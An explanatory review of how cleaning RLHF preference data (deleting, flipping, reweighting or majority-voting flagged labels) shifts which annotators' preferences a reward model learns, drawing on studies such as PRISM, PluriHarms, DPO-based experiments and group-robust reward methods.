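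| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the questions and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or misuses the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
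| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may still be unsettled | Train on it, and represent differing views |

A mislabel is usually a measurement artifact, and a minority preference is a genuine preference. Many labels on no-answer pairs would be non-attitudes.

To see how often people contradict themselves, the researchers compared the scores each person gave to similar items within each dataset, PRISM and PluriHarms. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers counted a difference of 15 or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The median annotator was inconsistent in 56.4% of their comparisons in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

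But similar items aren't always identical. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent comparisons in PRISM involved identical answers, and only 44 of those also involved the same model. In the rest, the annotator may have had good reason to give different scores. In an appendix that uses a much wider pool of similar prompts, the inconsistent share in PRISM is 55%, so the figure depends heavily on which comparisons are included.

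#### The 44 repeated cases

The 44 exact repeats are the clearest evidence, with scores that differ by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases).** Asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, a chatbot declined to take sides. The same person scored this reply at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.
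- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases).** A chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and an annotator scored the reply at 47 and 1.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case).** A chatbot agreed that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, and an annotator scored the reply at 63 and 85.

The researchers selected only cases where the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received consistent scores. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. But each PRISM rating is part of a whole conversation, and a canned greeting might reasonably score lower in the middle of one than at the start.

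#### The effect of wording

PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar prompts. It judged three to be the same request in different words, and for these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

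In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse. Annotators put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and annotators as a group may have disagreed. They scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average than the second. Random carelessness would not shift many annotators' scores in the same direction, so the wording probably made the first request seem more dangerous to many of them.

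### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of excluding inconsistent annotators. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they measured consistency indirectly. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings on that theme by the variance of an equal number of the same person's ratings drawn at random. They then split the annotators at the median of this ratio.

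The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Each verdict was the majority view of five randomly drawn annotators, with scores above 50 counted as harmful.

An appendix reports that verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines both counts, keeping only the more consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. Some close verdicts would change even if the researchers split the annotators at random, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The effect on the average is also smaller than the abstract suggests, because removing one of two equal halves that differ by 13 points moves the overall mean by about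 6.6.

The measure may penalise careful annotators. An annotator who rates a mild question about privacy at 10 and a plan to stalk someone at 90 has high variance within the theme, while one who rates everything about privacy at 80 has none. The first annotator looks less consistent but may be drawing finer distinctions.

The annotators removed by filtering on this ratio tended to take a more permissive view of harm than those who remained. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias and not just random noise. It could equally mean that the filter works against a particular opinion. Choosing between these explanations would require the permissive annotators to label identical examples more than once.

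Race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry about minorities, which is that filtering out inconsistent annotators mainly removes members of minority groups.

The result is reassuring, but it is not conclusive because the PluriHarms analysis covered only 97 annotators. The estimated ratio was 0.031 higher for Black annotators, with a 95% margin of plus or minus about 0.08. The top of that range, 0.11, is larger than the typical difference of about 0.09 between annotators. A minority preference also does not have to follow demographic lines, and people with permissive views on harm may come from every group.

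Consistency checks also miss mistakes that an annotator makes consistently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will repeat their choices and make similar ones on related pairs. So will someone who reads the scale backwards, and flipping all of that person's labels would be right. Saravanan et al. and Ghafouri et al. both acknowledge that a stable misreading looks just like a stable preference. To find a misreading of this kind, a developer has to ask annotators how they understood the task.

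A changed answer also doesn't show that a person's view is worthless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. In the kidney study, participants who considered more of the patients' features gave less stable answers, so a strict consistency filter would tend to remove them.

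## How far does cleaning change whose preferences the reward model learns?

In the earlier example, 70 annotators prefer answer A, 30 prefer answer B and nobody makes a labelling mistake. If a detector flags all 30 labels for B and the developer keeps them, the reward model learns a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of A, which corresponds to a 70% chance that an annotator prefers A.

Halving the weight of the flagged labels raises the gap to ln(70/15), or 1.54, and the chance to 82%. A 50/50 soft label moves the model further than half weight does, because it transfers half of each vote for B to A.

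Deleting or flipping the 30 labels makes the data unanimous, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only early stopping or regularisation (a penalty on large values) can limit the gap. To allow a comparison, the last two columns of the table add a penalty of D²/2 to the total loss, though the size of this penalty is arbitrary.

| Treatment of the 30 labels | Support for A and B | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty | Chance of preferring A, with penalty |
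|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 70 and 30 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 69% |
| Half weight | 70 and 15 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 81% |
| Even soft label | 85 and 15 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 83% |
| Delete | 70 and 0 | no limit | 3.08 | 96% |
| Flip | 100 and 0 | no limit | 3.36 | 97% |

Deleting and flipping have almost the same effect on the gap, but deleting leaves the 30 people out, while flipping counts them as supporters of the answer they rejected.

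Real detectors rarely catch every dissenting label. If this one flagged 15 of the 30 and the developer deleted only those, the gap would be 1.54, the same as if the developer had halved the weight of all 30.

### Pooled training already favours the majority

A defender of cleaning can reply that the 30 people don't get the answer they prefer whether or not the data is cleaned. The reward model ranks A first whether the gap is 0.85 or 3, so a developer who uses it to pick the better answer gets A every time.

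Training a language model on the uncleaned labels can have nearly the same result, turning a 70% majority into a near certainty. With DPO, a gap of D multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(D/β), where β is the scale of the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and the reference copy gives A and B equally often. A model that fully fits the gap of 0.85 then gives A about 4,800 times as often as B, though training may stop well before that point.

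Cleaning makes more difference when answers vary in several ways at once. Suppose the majority prefers answer A, which asks a question before recommending anything, and a minority prefers answer B, which recommends something immediately. The reward model adds up points for each feature, and before cleaning it gives A's style 0.85 points more than B's. If an answer in B's style is also more accurate, and accuracy adds 1.2 points, it scores higher than A. Halving the weight of the flagged examples widens the style gap to 1.54 points, so the more accurate answer then scores lower than A.

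### A group's share of the data

Suppose a group of annotators supplies 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, and a detector flags 35% of the group's pairs and 15% of everyone else's. Deletion removes 700 pairs from the group and 1,200 from the others. The group then has 1,300 of the remaining 8,100 pairs, so its share falls from 20% to 16%.

Although this drop is modest, deletion can remove a much larger share of the evidence of how the group's preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose the group agrees with the majority on 1,200 of its pairs and disagrees on the other 800. If 600 of the 700 flags fall on those 800 pairs, deletion removes three quarters of that evidence, while the group's share of the dataset falls by only a fifth.

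Flipping the labels would leave the group's share of pairs at 20%, so a developer who counted pairs per group would not notice that 600 of the group's labels now supported the majority's choice.

In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), a dataset curator said quality filters had discarded African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it was not "perfect English". This is one person's account, and it concerns text rather than preference labels.

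### How the loop feeds itself

Detectors tend to flag minority labels more often because the developer judges everyone's labels with a pooled reward model trained mostly on the majority's. In the 70 to 30 example, the model gives each label for A a probability of 70% and each label for B 30%, so the labels for B look less reliable even if no annotator made a mistake.

Repeated cleaning can make this worse. Suppose a developer deletes any label that the model gives a probability below 25%. The 30 labels for B are above this threshold at first. But if another filter removes ten of them, the retrained model gives each of the remaining 20 a probability of 22%. The next round then deletes all 20, even though the labels themselves haven't changed.

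In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) divided COMPAS, a dataset of 5,278 records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, into four sets by outcome and gender. The smallest set had the highest loss throughout training, so a filter that discards high-loss examples would remove a larger share of that set than of any other.

They then deliberately mislabeled some examples and applied such a filter, which repeatedly trains a model and keeps the examples with the lowest losses. Accuracy rose, but the model treated men and women less equally by both measures they used. A developer who checked only accuracy would have approved the filter. The experiment used a simple linear model and compared groups of people in the records rather than groups of annotators, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in preference data.

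A developer can stop the scores from drifting by using a fixed outside reward model as the detector. That model may still favour the majority's preferences, because it also learned from pooled preferences.

### A cleaning rule with its sign reversed

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairs that a common cleaning rule would delete. The researchers wanted reward models for seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their data came from PRISM, whose participants live in 75 countries.

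For each country, they compared the labels with the scores of a general reward model. They discarded the pairs on which the label and the scores agreed, since the general model had already learned those preferences. They kept the rest because the disagreements could show what was distinctive about the country.

The full method also gives less weight to strong disagreements, on the grounds that they are more likely to be errors or extreme views. If g is the general model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, the standard weight is e^g when g is negative and 1 otherwise. A pair with g = −1.4 gets a weight of about 0.25.

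The table shows how often the resulting models predicted the labels on test pairs, averaged over the seven countries. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Training data | All test pairs | Pairs where the general model opposes the label | Pairs where it supports the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the general model | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
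| Disagreements only | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 36% |
| All pairs, strong disagreements given less weight | 61.1% | 18.2% | about 92% |
| Disagreements only, strong ones given less weight | 62.7% | 40.6% | about 78% |
| The same with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

Training only on disagreements did worse than guessing, because the model learned to reverse the general model's choices everywhere, even on the many questions where people in the country shared the usual preference. Minority labels are informative, but training on them alone misrepresents the minority's preferences.

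The fourth row is the most relevant to cleaning, because it amounts to ordinary reweighting with an outside reward model as the detector. Compared with training on all the pairs equally, it lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but accuracy on the pairs that set the country apart fell by a third, from 27.4% to 18.2%. Overall accuracy can therefore fail to reflect most of the loss. When Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger general model, Tülu 3, this reweighting slightly raised overall accuracy.

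The full method beats ordinary training by only 1.3 points after tuning, but the choice of pairs did matter. With equal amounts of data and the same weighting, accuracy was 63.7% with the selected pairs and 60.3% with randomly chosen ones. The selection in that test was milder than the basic rule, since it also kept pairs on which the general model only weakly agreed with the label.

#### What the disagreements contain

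Some of the disagreements have nothing to do with culture. A Canadian participant asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. They preferred an encouraging answer to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the user. The general model scored the second answer more than six points higher.

In this case the reward model is wrong, and the label is neither a mistake nor a minority preference. A developer who used that model to clean the data would have deleted or flipped a sound label. Oh and colleagues caution that disagreement with the general model is a convenient measure of distinctiveness, not proof of an authentic cultural value.

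### When a majority vote does the cleaning

Developers who have several labels for an item often reduce them to a majority vote, which overrules every dissenting label without using a detector. The practice looks good on measures of agreement. Two labels drawn at random from the 70 to 30 split match 58% of the time, and they always match once the developer has deleted the 30. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, warns that aiming for high agreement scores therefore rewards removing divergent annotators, whether or not they were wrong.

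A vote may overrule the people with the most at stake. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that voting on whether a statement is offensive often obscures the opinion of the group that the statement targets.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where such disagreements occur in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", and the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

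The workers had also highlighted the words that led to their choice. When two of them gave such a post different labels, their highlighted words overlapped substantially 73% of the time, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. This suggests they had read the post properly but had different thresholds for the labels. With only three labels per post, Muhumuza and colleagues can't rule out that some were mistakes.

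A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the posts where the workers had agreed and on 58% of those where they had split. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a random one of the three workers would match a two-to-one majority only 67% of the time. The classifier's confidence is more worrying, because when it was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%.

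Soft labels reduced that figure to 65% but hardly changed the accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues did not test reward models and present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

Voting can also make one answer look more popular than it is. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, a majority of participants accepted each of the three answers about equally often, on 79, 80 and 73 of the 107 prompts. But choosing only the most accepted answer to each prompt selected the first answer 57 times, the second 36 times and the third 14 times.

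#### Effects on a trained language model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in the language model itself. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. At least two people rated each answer, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

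The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers.

| Handling of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

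Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority vote, but it also supplied about three times as many ratings to train on. Averaging is a fairer comparison because, like majority vote, it leaves one rating per answer. It still worked 45% better than majority vote. The amount of data doesn't explain that difference, unless many answers had no majority and were left out of majority vote's training data.

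Only about 15% of the answers had full agreement, so the models trained on them had far less to learn from. Their poor result may reflect this shortage of data rather than a problem with strict cleaning.

A larger reduction in toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents people more fairly, because someone with a permissive view of what counts as toxic might want a smaller reduction. The experiment shows that how disagreement is handled can change a model's behaviour considerably, but it doesn't show that the change favours the minority.

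Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White participants scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants, respectively. A cleaning method that removed more labels from one of these groups could therefore shift the model's behaviour. Whether ratings were combined by averaging or voting changed toxicity by 0.071, twice as much as the gender of the raters did.

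### Do detectors flag some groups more often?

No published study appears to measure how often cleaning methods delete preference pairs from different groups of annotators. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may "remove minority viewpoints", but their benchmark doesn't test for it.

The closest evidence comes from Oh and colleagues' study of seven countries. Deleting every test pair on which Tülu 3 disagreed with the label would remove 31% of the Canadian pairs, 48% of the Mexican pairs, and between 34% and 38% of the pairs from each of the other five countries. If Canada and Mexico had each supplied 1,000 pairs, about 690 Canadian and 520 Mexican pairs would remain.

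The Mexican figure seems to come from only 122 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about nine points. Oh and colleagues also left out the United States and the United Kingdom, whose preferences they treat as the majority's. The figures therefore show that rates can differ between countries, but not that they are higher for minorities than for the majority.

#### Evidence from records about people

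Researchers have measured flag rates by group in other kinds of data. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023, later extended), Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on the labels in five datasets on income, credit and heart disease, and compared the results by sex, race and age. In most cases, Cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group, such as men or White people, than of the disadvantaged group.

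This counts against the idea that detectors always flag disadvantaged groups disproportionately. But Guha and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether the groups' error rates differed. They suggest that detectors may catch only the kinds of error that affect the majority, in which case a low flag rate could mean that a group's mistakes remain in the data.

They also flipped the flagged labels and retrained the models. Of 21 combinations of dataset, group and model, accuracy improved in 13. The effect on fairness depended on the definition:

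| Fairness measure | Better | Worse | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity: among people with a positive label, the model finds the same share in each group | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Predictive parity: positive predictions are equally reliable for each group | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Flipping labels therefore helped by one standard but hurt more often than it helped by the other. The paper's title reflects its combined results for all types of cleaning, including the repair of missing values and outliers. Overall, cleaning worsened fairness more often than it improved it.

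#### Language models as detectors

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring for developers who use a language model to check labels. Across four datasets and three models, the best predictor of how often the models agreed with annotators was how much the annotators disagreed with each other, rather than demographic differences. However, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports biases towards particular groups, even in models not instructed to imitate one.

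Cleaning may reduce the influence of minority preferences even if flags are spread evenly across groups. If a detector's predictions differ from people's labels mostly on contested questions, it will flag mostly those questions, which are where minority preferences occur.

#### Minorities that cross demographic lines

Demographic categories may not identify some minorities. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), conservatives, moderates and liberals did not differ significantly in how well their labels matched the aggregated ones. Ali and colleagues found a lot of disagreement within every demographic group they compared. The consistency filter that reportedly reversed 18.6% of verdicts on harm mostly affected people with permissive views, and demographic traits did little to identify them.

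Most people probably hold some minority preference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and every other value in fewer than a quarter. Participants who didn't mention a value may not oppose it, but they openly disagreed about some features, such as safety guardrails. A filter could remove examples mainly from one side of that dispute even if it deleted equal shares of the examples from men and women.

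Researchers could measure much of this with existing data, because PRISM also records its participants' demographic details. *PEBS* (2026) trained a pooled reward model on the preferences of 1,113 participants and tested it on 5,402 pairs from 278 others. The model correctly predicted 64% of their choices, so a rule that flags every label that differs from the model's prediction would flag the other 36%. Counting those flags by country, age or stated values would give the missing deletion rates.

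### Noise harms minorities too

Leaving the data alone also affects whose preferences the model learns. In the earlier dataset, a group has 800 pairs that reflect a different preference. If 10% of the other annotators' 8,000 labels are mistakes, another 800 labels go against the majority pattern. The data then contains as many misleading examples as real examples of the group's preference, and the model can't distinguish them unless their prompts differ in some recognizable way.

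*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) describes this problem in methods designed to help minorities. These methods train a classifier, then retrain on the examples it gets wrong, because those tend to include minority examples. As label noise increases, more mislabelled majority examples enter the retraining set and drown out the minority ones.

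A robust loss in the first step did not solve the problem. A classifier that resists wrong labels disagrees with them, and that disagreement puts them in the collection. The method of Oh and colleagues has a similar weakness because it also selects pairs by disagreement, which is one reason to give the strongest disagreements less weight.

Removing only the 800 mistakes would make the group's preferences easier to learn, but removing all 1,600 unusual labels would erase them. Cleaning helps the group only if the developer has evidence, such as repeated labels, to distinguish mistakes from the group's actual preferences.

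## What can be done with flagged pairs that are not mistakes?

A sincere but unusual preference causes trouble in training because the usual reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. A developer who wants to keep such a preference can train a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer or scores answers differently for different people. The developer must still decide how much the preference should count when the language model can give only one answer.

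### Predicting a spread of scores

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of attention. They prove that hidden context leads a standard reward model to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others.

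That ranking can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, with equal numbers of labels for each pair. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A. A detector that flags negative reward gaps would flag the 60 labels that favor A over B, which are sincere and come from the majority.

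Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70% preference for A could mean a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons with other answers help the model to tell these apart. A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two camps with opposite views.

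They tested both versions on Anthropic-HH, where annotators labelled half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. With the first version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined. The drop shows that a hidden factor affects the labels.

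The spread of predicted scores can also change which answer ranks higher. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The version with fixed scores preferred it 32% of the time when it ranked answers by their average score, but 13% when it ranked them by the 1st percentile, a score that almost all of the predicted distribution exceeds. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs was 66% with either ranking, compared with 68% for the standard model.

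This cautious ranking protects people who strongly dislike an answer, but not those who strongly want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers an answer's score by one point for 80 students and raises it by ten for 20 others, the answer that mentions it ranks higher by average score but lower by 1st percentile. Mistakes also count as hidden context, so a wide spread of scores doesn't show what caused it.

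*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the idea for larger models. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and is trained to make the chosen answer's rating likely to exceed the rejected one's. Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks was 2.9% to 7.4% higher than for earlier methods. Developers can also label answers as good, normal or bad, so the model can learn that one answer is better than another even when both are bad. This is an alternative to deleting some no-answer pairs, though the extra labels raised average accuracy on three of the benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. The benchmarks measure whether the model picks the accepted answer, so they don't show whether two peaks in a distribution match two real groups of people.

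### Separate scores for people and groups

If a dataset records who gave each label, a flagged pair can be evidence of that person's preferences. Movva and colleagues tried this on Community Alignment, a preference dataset with annotator IDs. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 percentage points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

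Movva and colleagues gave each frequent annotator a personal weight for one feature, formatting. They started from an average estimated from the less active half of the annotators, then adjusted it using up to 16 of the person's conversations. This raised the AUC on the person's other conversations by at most 1.1%. They chose formatting because it carries little risk, whereas a model that adapts to political views could create an echo chamber.

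Few people label enough pairs to train a full reward model of their own, so other methods pool them into groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, alternate between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and fitting a reward model for each group. They prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group, by an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They then train the language model to maximise

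the lowest value, across groups, of (average reward for the group − β × distance from the reference copy)

Training therefore concentrates on whichever group the current language model serves worst.

Training a separate reward model for each group works poorly for small groups, because each model learns only from its own group's labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that a minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before this method served it roughly as well as the majority. The paper's alternative trains one layer of the reward model on everyone's labels and gives each group its own weights on top. The table shows how well the resulting language models satisfied the minority.

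| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: separate models | Film reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: separate models | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The scores were 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics when the true preferences were known. Sharing helped most when the minority had few labels, and on mathematics it did worse once the minority had 15% or more. The separate mathematics models scored higher at 1% than at 5%, which a shortage of data can't explain, so some of the differences may be chance.

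Both experiments used formulas in place of human annotators. In the mathematics task, for example, the majority's formula rewarded short answers, the minority's rewarded step-by-step explanations, and both gave some weight to correctness. Real groups are less uniform, and a developer may not know which group each annotator belongs to.

### The same pair, treated in opposite ways

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to protect the worst-served group. The method tracks each group's losses during training and gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high. It also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. The method improved results for the worst-served groups on survey data about global opinions. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too cautious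 and lower average performance.

Robust losses also treat a high loss as the sign of a mistake. Suppose one group supplies 900 labels for answer A, another supplies 100 for answer B, and the model isn't told which group is asking. Ordinary training stops at a gap of 2.2, where the model gives A a 90% chance. The average loss is then 0.11 for the first group and 2.30 for the second. The table shows what would happen next under three objectives.

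| Objective | Second group's share of the total push at a gap of 2.2 | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 50% | stays at 2.2 |
| Hölder-DPO, the fading loss described earlier | 1% | ever further towards A |
| Lowest possible loss for the worst-served group | 100% | a tie |

If the second group really prefers B, the fading loss ignores nearly all the evidence of that preference. If the second group misread the instructions and everyone prefers A, the worst-group objective gives up a correct ranking because of a mistake. The labels and losses are identical in both cases. Including the asker's group in the model's input would let it give each group a different answer, but if the second group misread the instructions, the model would learn that mistake as the group's preference.

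Oh and colleagues tried both policies on the same pairs in their study of seven countries. The weighting described earlier gives a pair less influence when its label strongly disagrees with the general reward model. The reverse weighting gives such a pair more influence, about four times the usual amount when the model scores the rejected answer 1.4 points higher.

| Weight on strong disagreements | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the general model opposes the label |
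|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Unchanged | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Raised | 56.6% | 46.7% |

Raising the weights taught the model much more about what set each country apart, but made it worse overall.

Label errors can also cause a method meant to protect a minority group to neglect it. In an experiment in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), researchers trained a classifier on two majority groups of 450 examples each and a minority group of 100, after reversing 20% of the labels in one majority group. That group then had the highest loss, so the standard worst-group method trained on it alone. The paper's own method avoided this failure by also accounting for how the groups affect one another.

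### Combining the two

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines trimming with worst-case training. It builds on a method for when the groups are unknown, which trains on the examples with the highest losses. DORO first sets aside a small share of examples with the highest losses, because these are the most likely to be errors. With 1,000 examples, it might drop the 10 with the highest losses and then concentrate on the next 200 or so.

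The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group on three classification tasks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Worst-case training after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA, hair colour in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Worst-case training alone did slightly worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. Trimming improved worst-case training on all three, but only the CelebA gains over ordinary training are large compared with the variation between runs.

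The trimmed share has to be small. On CelebA, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. Accuracy for the worst-served group was highest when DORO trimmed 0.5%, and it fell when DORO trimmed too much. In preference data, the suspected error rate is often larger than the share of data from the groups that need protection. Estimates for Anthropic-HH range from 7% to 39%. In the two-group example, trimming 10% would remove all 100 of the second group's labels, leaving none to protect.

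DORO also doesn't remove the need to know who belongs to which group. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in their validation data to choose the best model, and found it very hard to choose one without them.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) offers another way to separate the two kinds of high loss. It argues that wrong labels have erratic losses during training, whereas the losses of minority examples stay high. Its method gives extra weight to high-loss examples, and it kept its advantage when the researchers randomly reversed 10% or 20% of the labels in a set of photographs. This suggests that the method tolerates random errors, but the test did not involve annotators with different preferences. An annotator who misreads the instructions the same way each time could also produce losses that stay high.

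### Spending new labels on the people a model predicts worst

New labels can supply evidence that no weighting of the old ones can. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study whom to ask when a developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons and an AI model guesses the rest. Each person's score is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, and a human label counts as having no error. The method, called WAPA, chooses comparisons one at a time by

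expected gain ≈ expected error of the AI label × priority of the person × (person's current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

When ρ is 1, the last factor has no effect. When ρ is −5, as in the main experiments, the same improvement counts about twice as much for a person with a score of 0.75 as for one with 0.90. Larger AI models are used to estimate the small model's expected squared error. If the small model gives an answer a 20% chance of being preferred and the larger ones average 90%, that error is 0.58. If both figures are 90%, it is 0.09.

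Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on artificial personas. They simulated human labels for 20% of the comparisons by using the dataset's own labels, then trained language models with DPO. WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. The best competing method recovered 50% to 59%, although the final scores differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

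Favoring badly represented people contributed little to WAPA's lead over random selection. For the worst-represented tenth, that lead was around five points of label quality, while changing ρ from 1 to −5 with equal priorities added at most 0.29 points. Most of the benefit came from finding AI labels that were likely to be wrong. In a check on two collections of personas, four priority settings changed each measure of the trained models by no more than 0.13 points.

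A developer could use the same rule to decide which flagged pairs to recheck first, but the rule assumes that every new human label is right. Careless annotators are also hard to predict, so the developer could spend much of the budget on them. Repeating some questions first would help to identify these annotators.

### Overriding a sincere preference

Protecting minority preferences does not help when the majority holds the preference that worries the developer. Voters on LMArena often chose answers that complied with toxic requests over answers that refused. Movva and colleagues made the reward model much safer by reversing up to 1,000 of those votes.

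One reason to override sincere preferences is that they can harm other people. A user who plans to rob a neighbour may sincerely prefer the answer that helps, and would choose it again, but the neighbour has no say in the label. Visitors to LMArena were also judging answers to their own questions, not deciding how a chatbot should treat everyone. Other annotators disagree with them. In Anthropic-HH, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, so a developer who picks one dataset over the other has already chosen between the two preferences.

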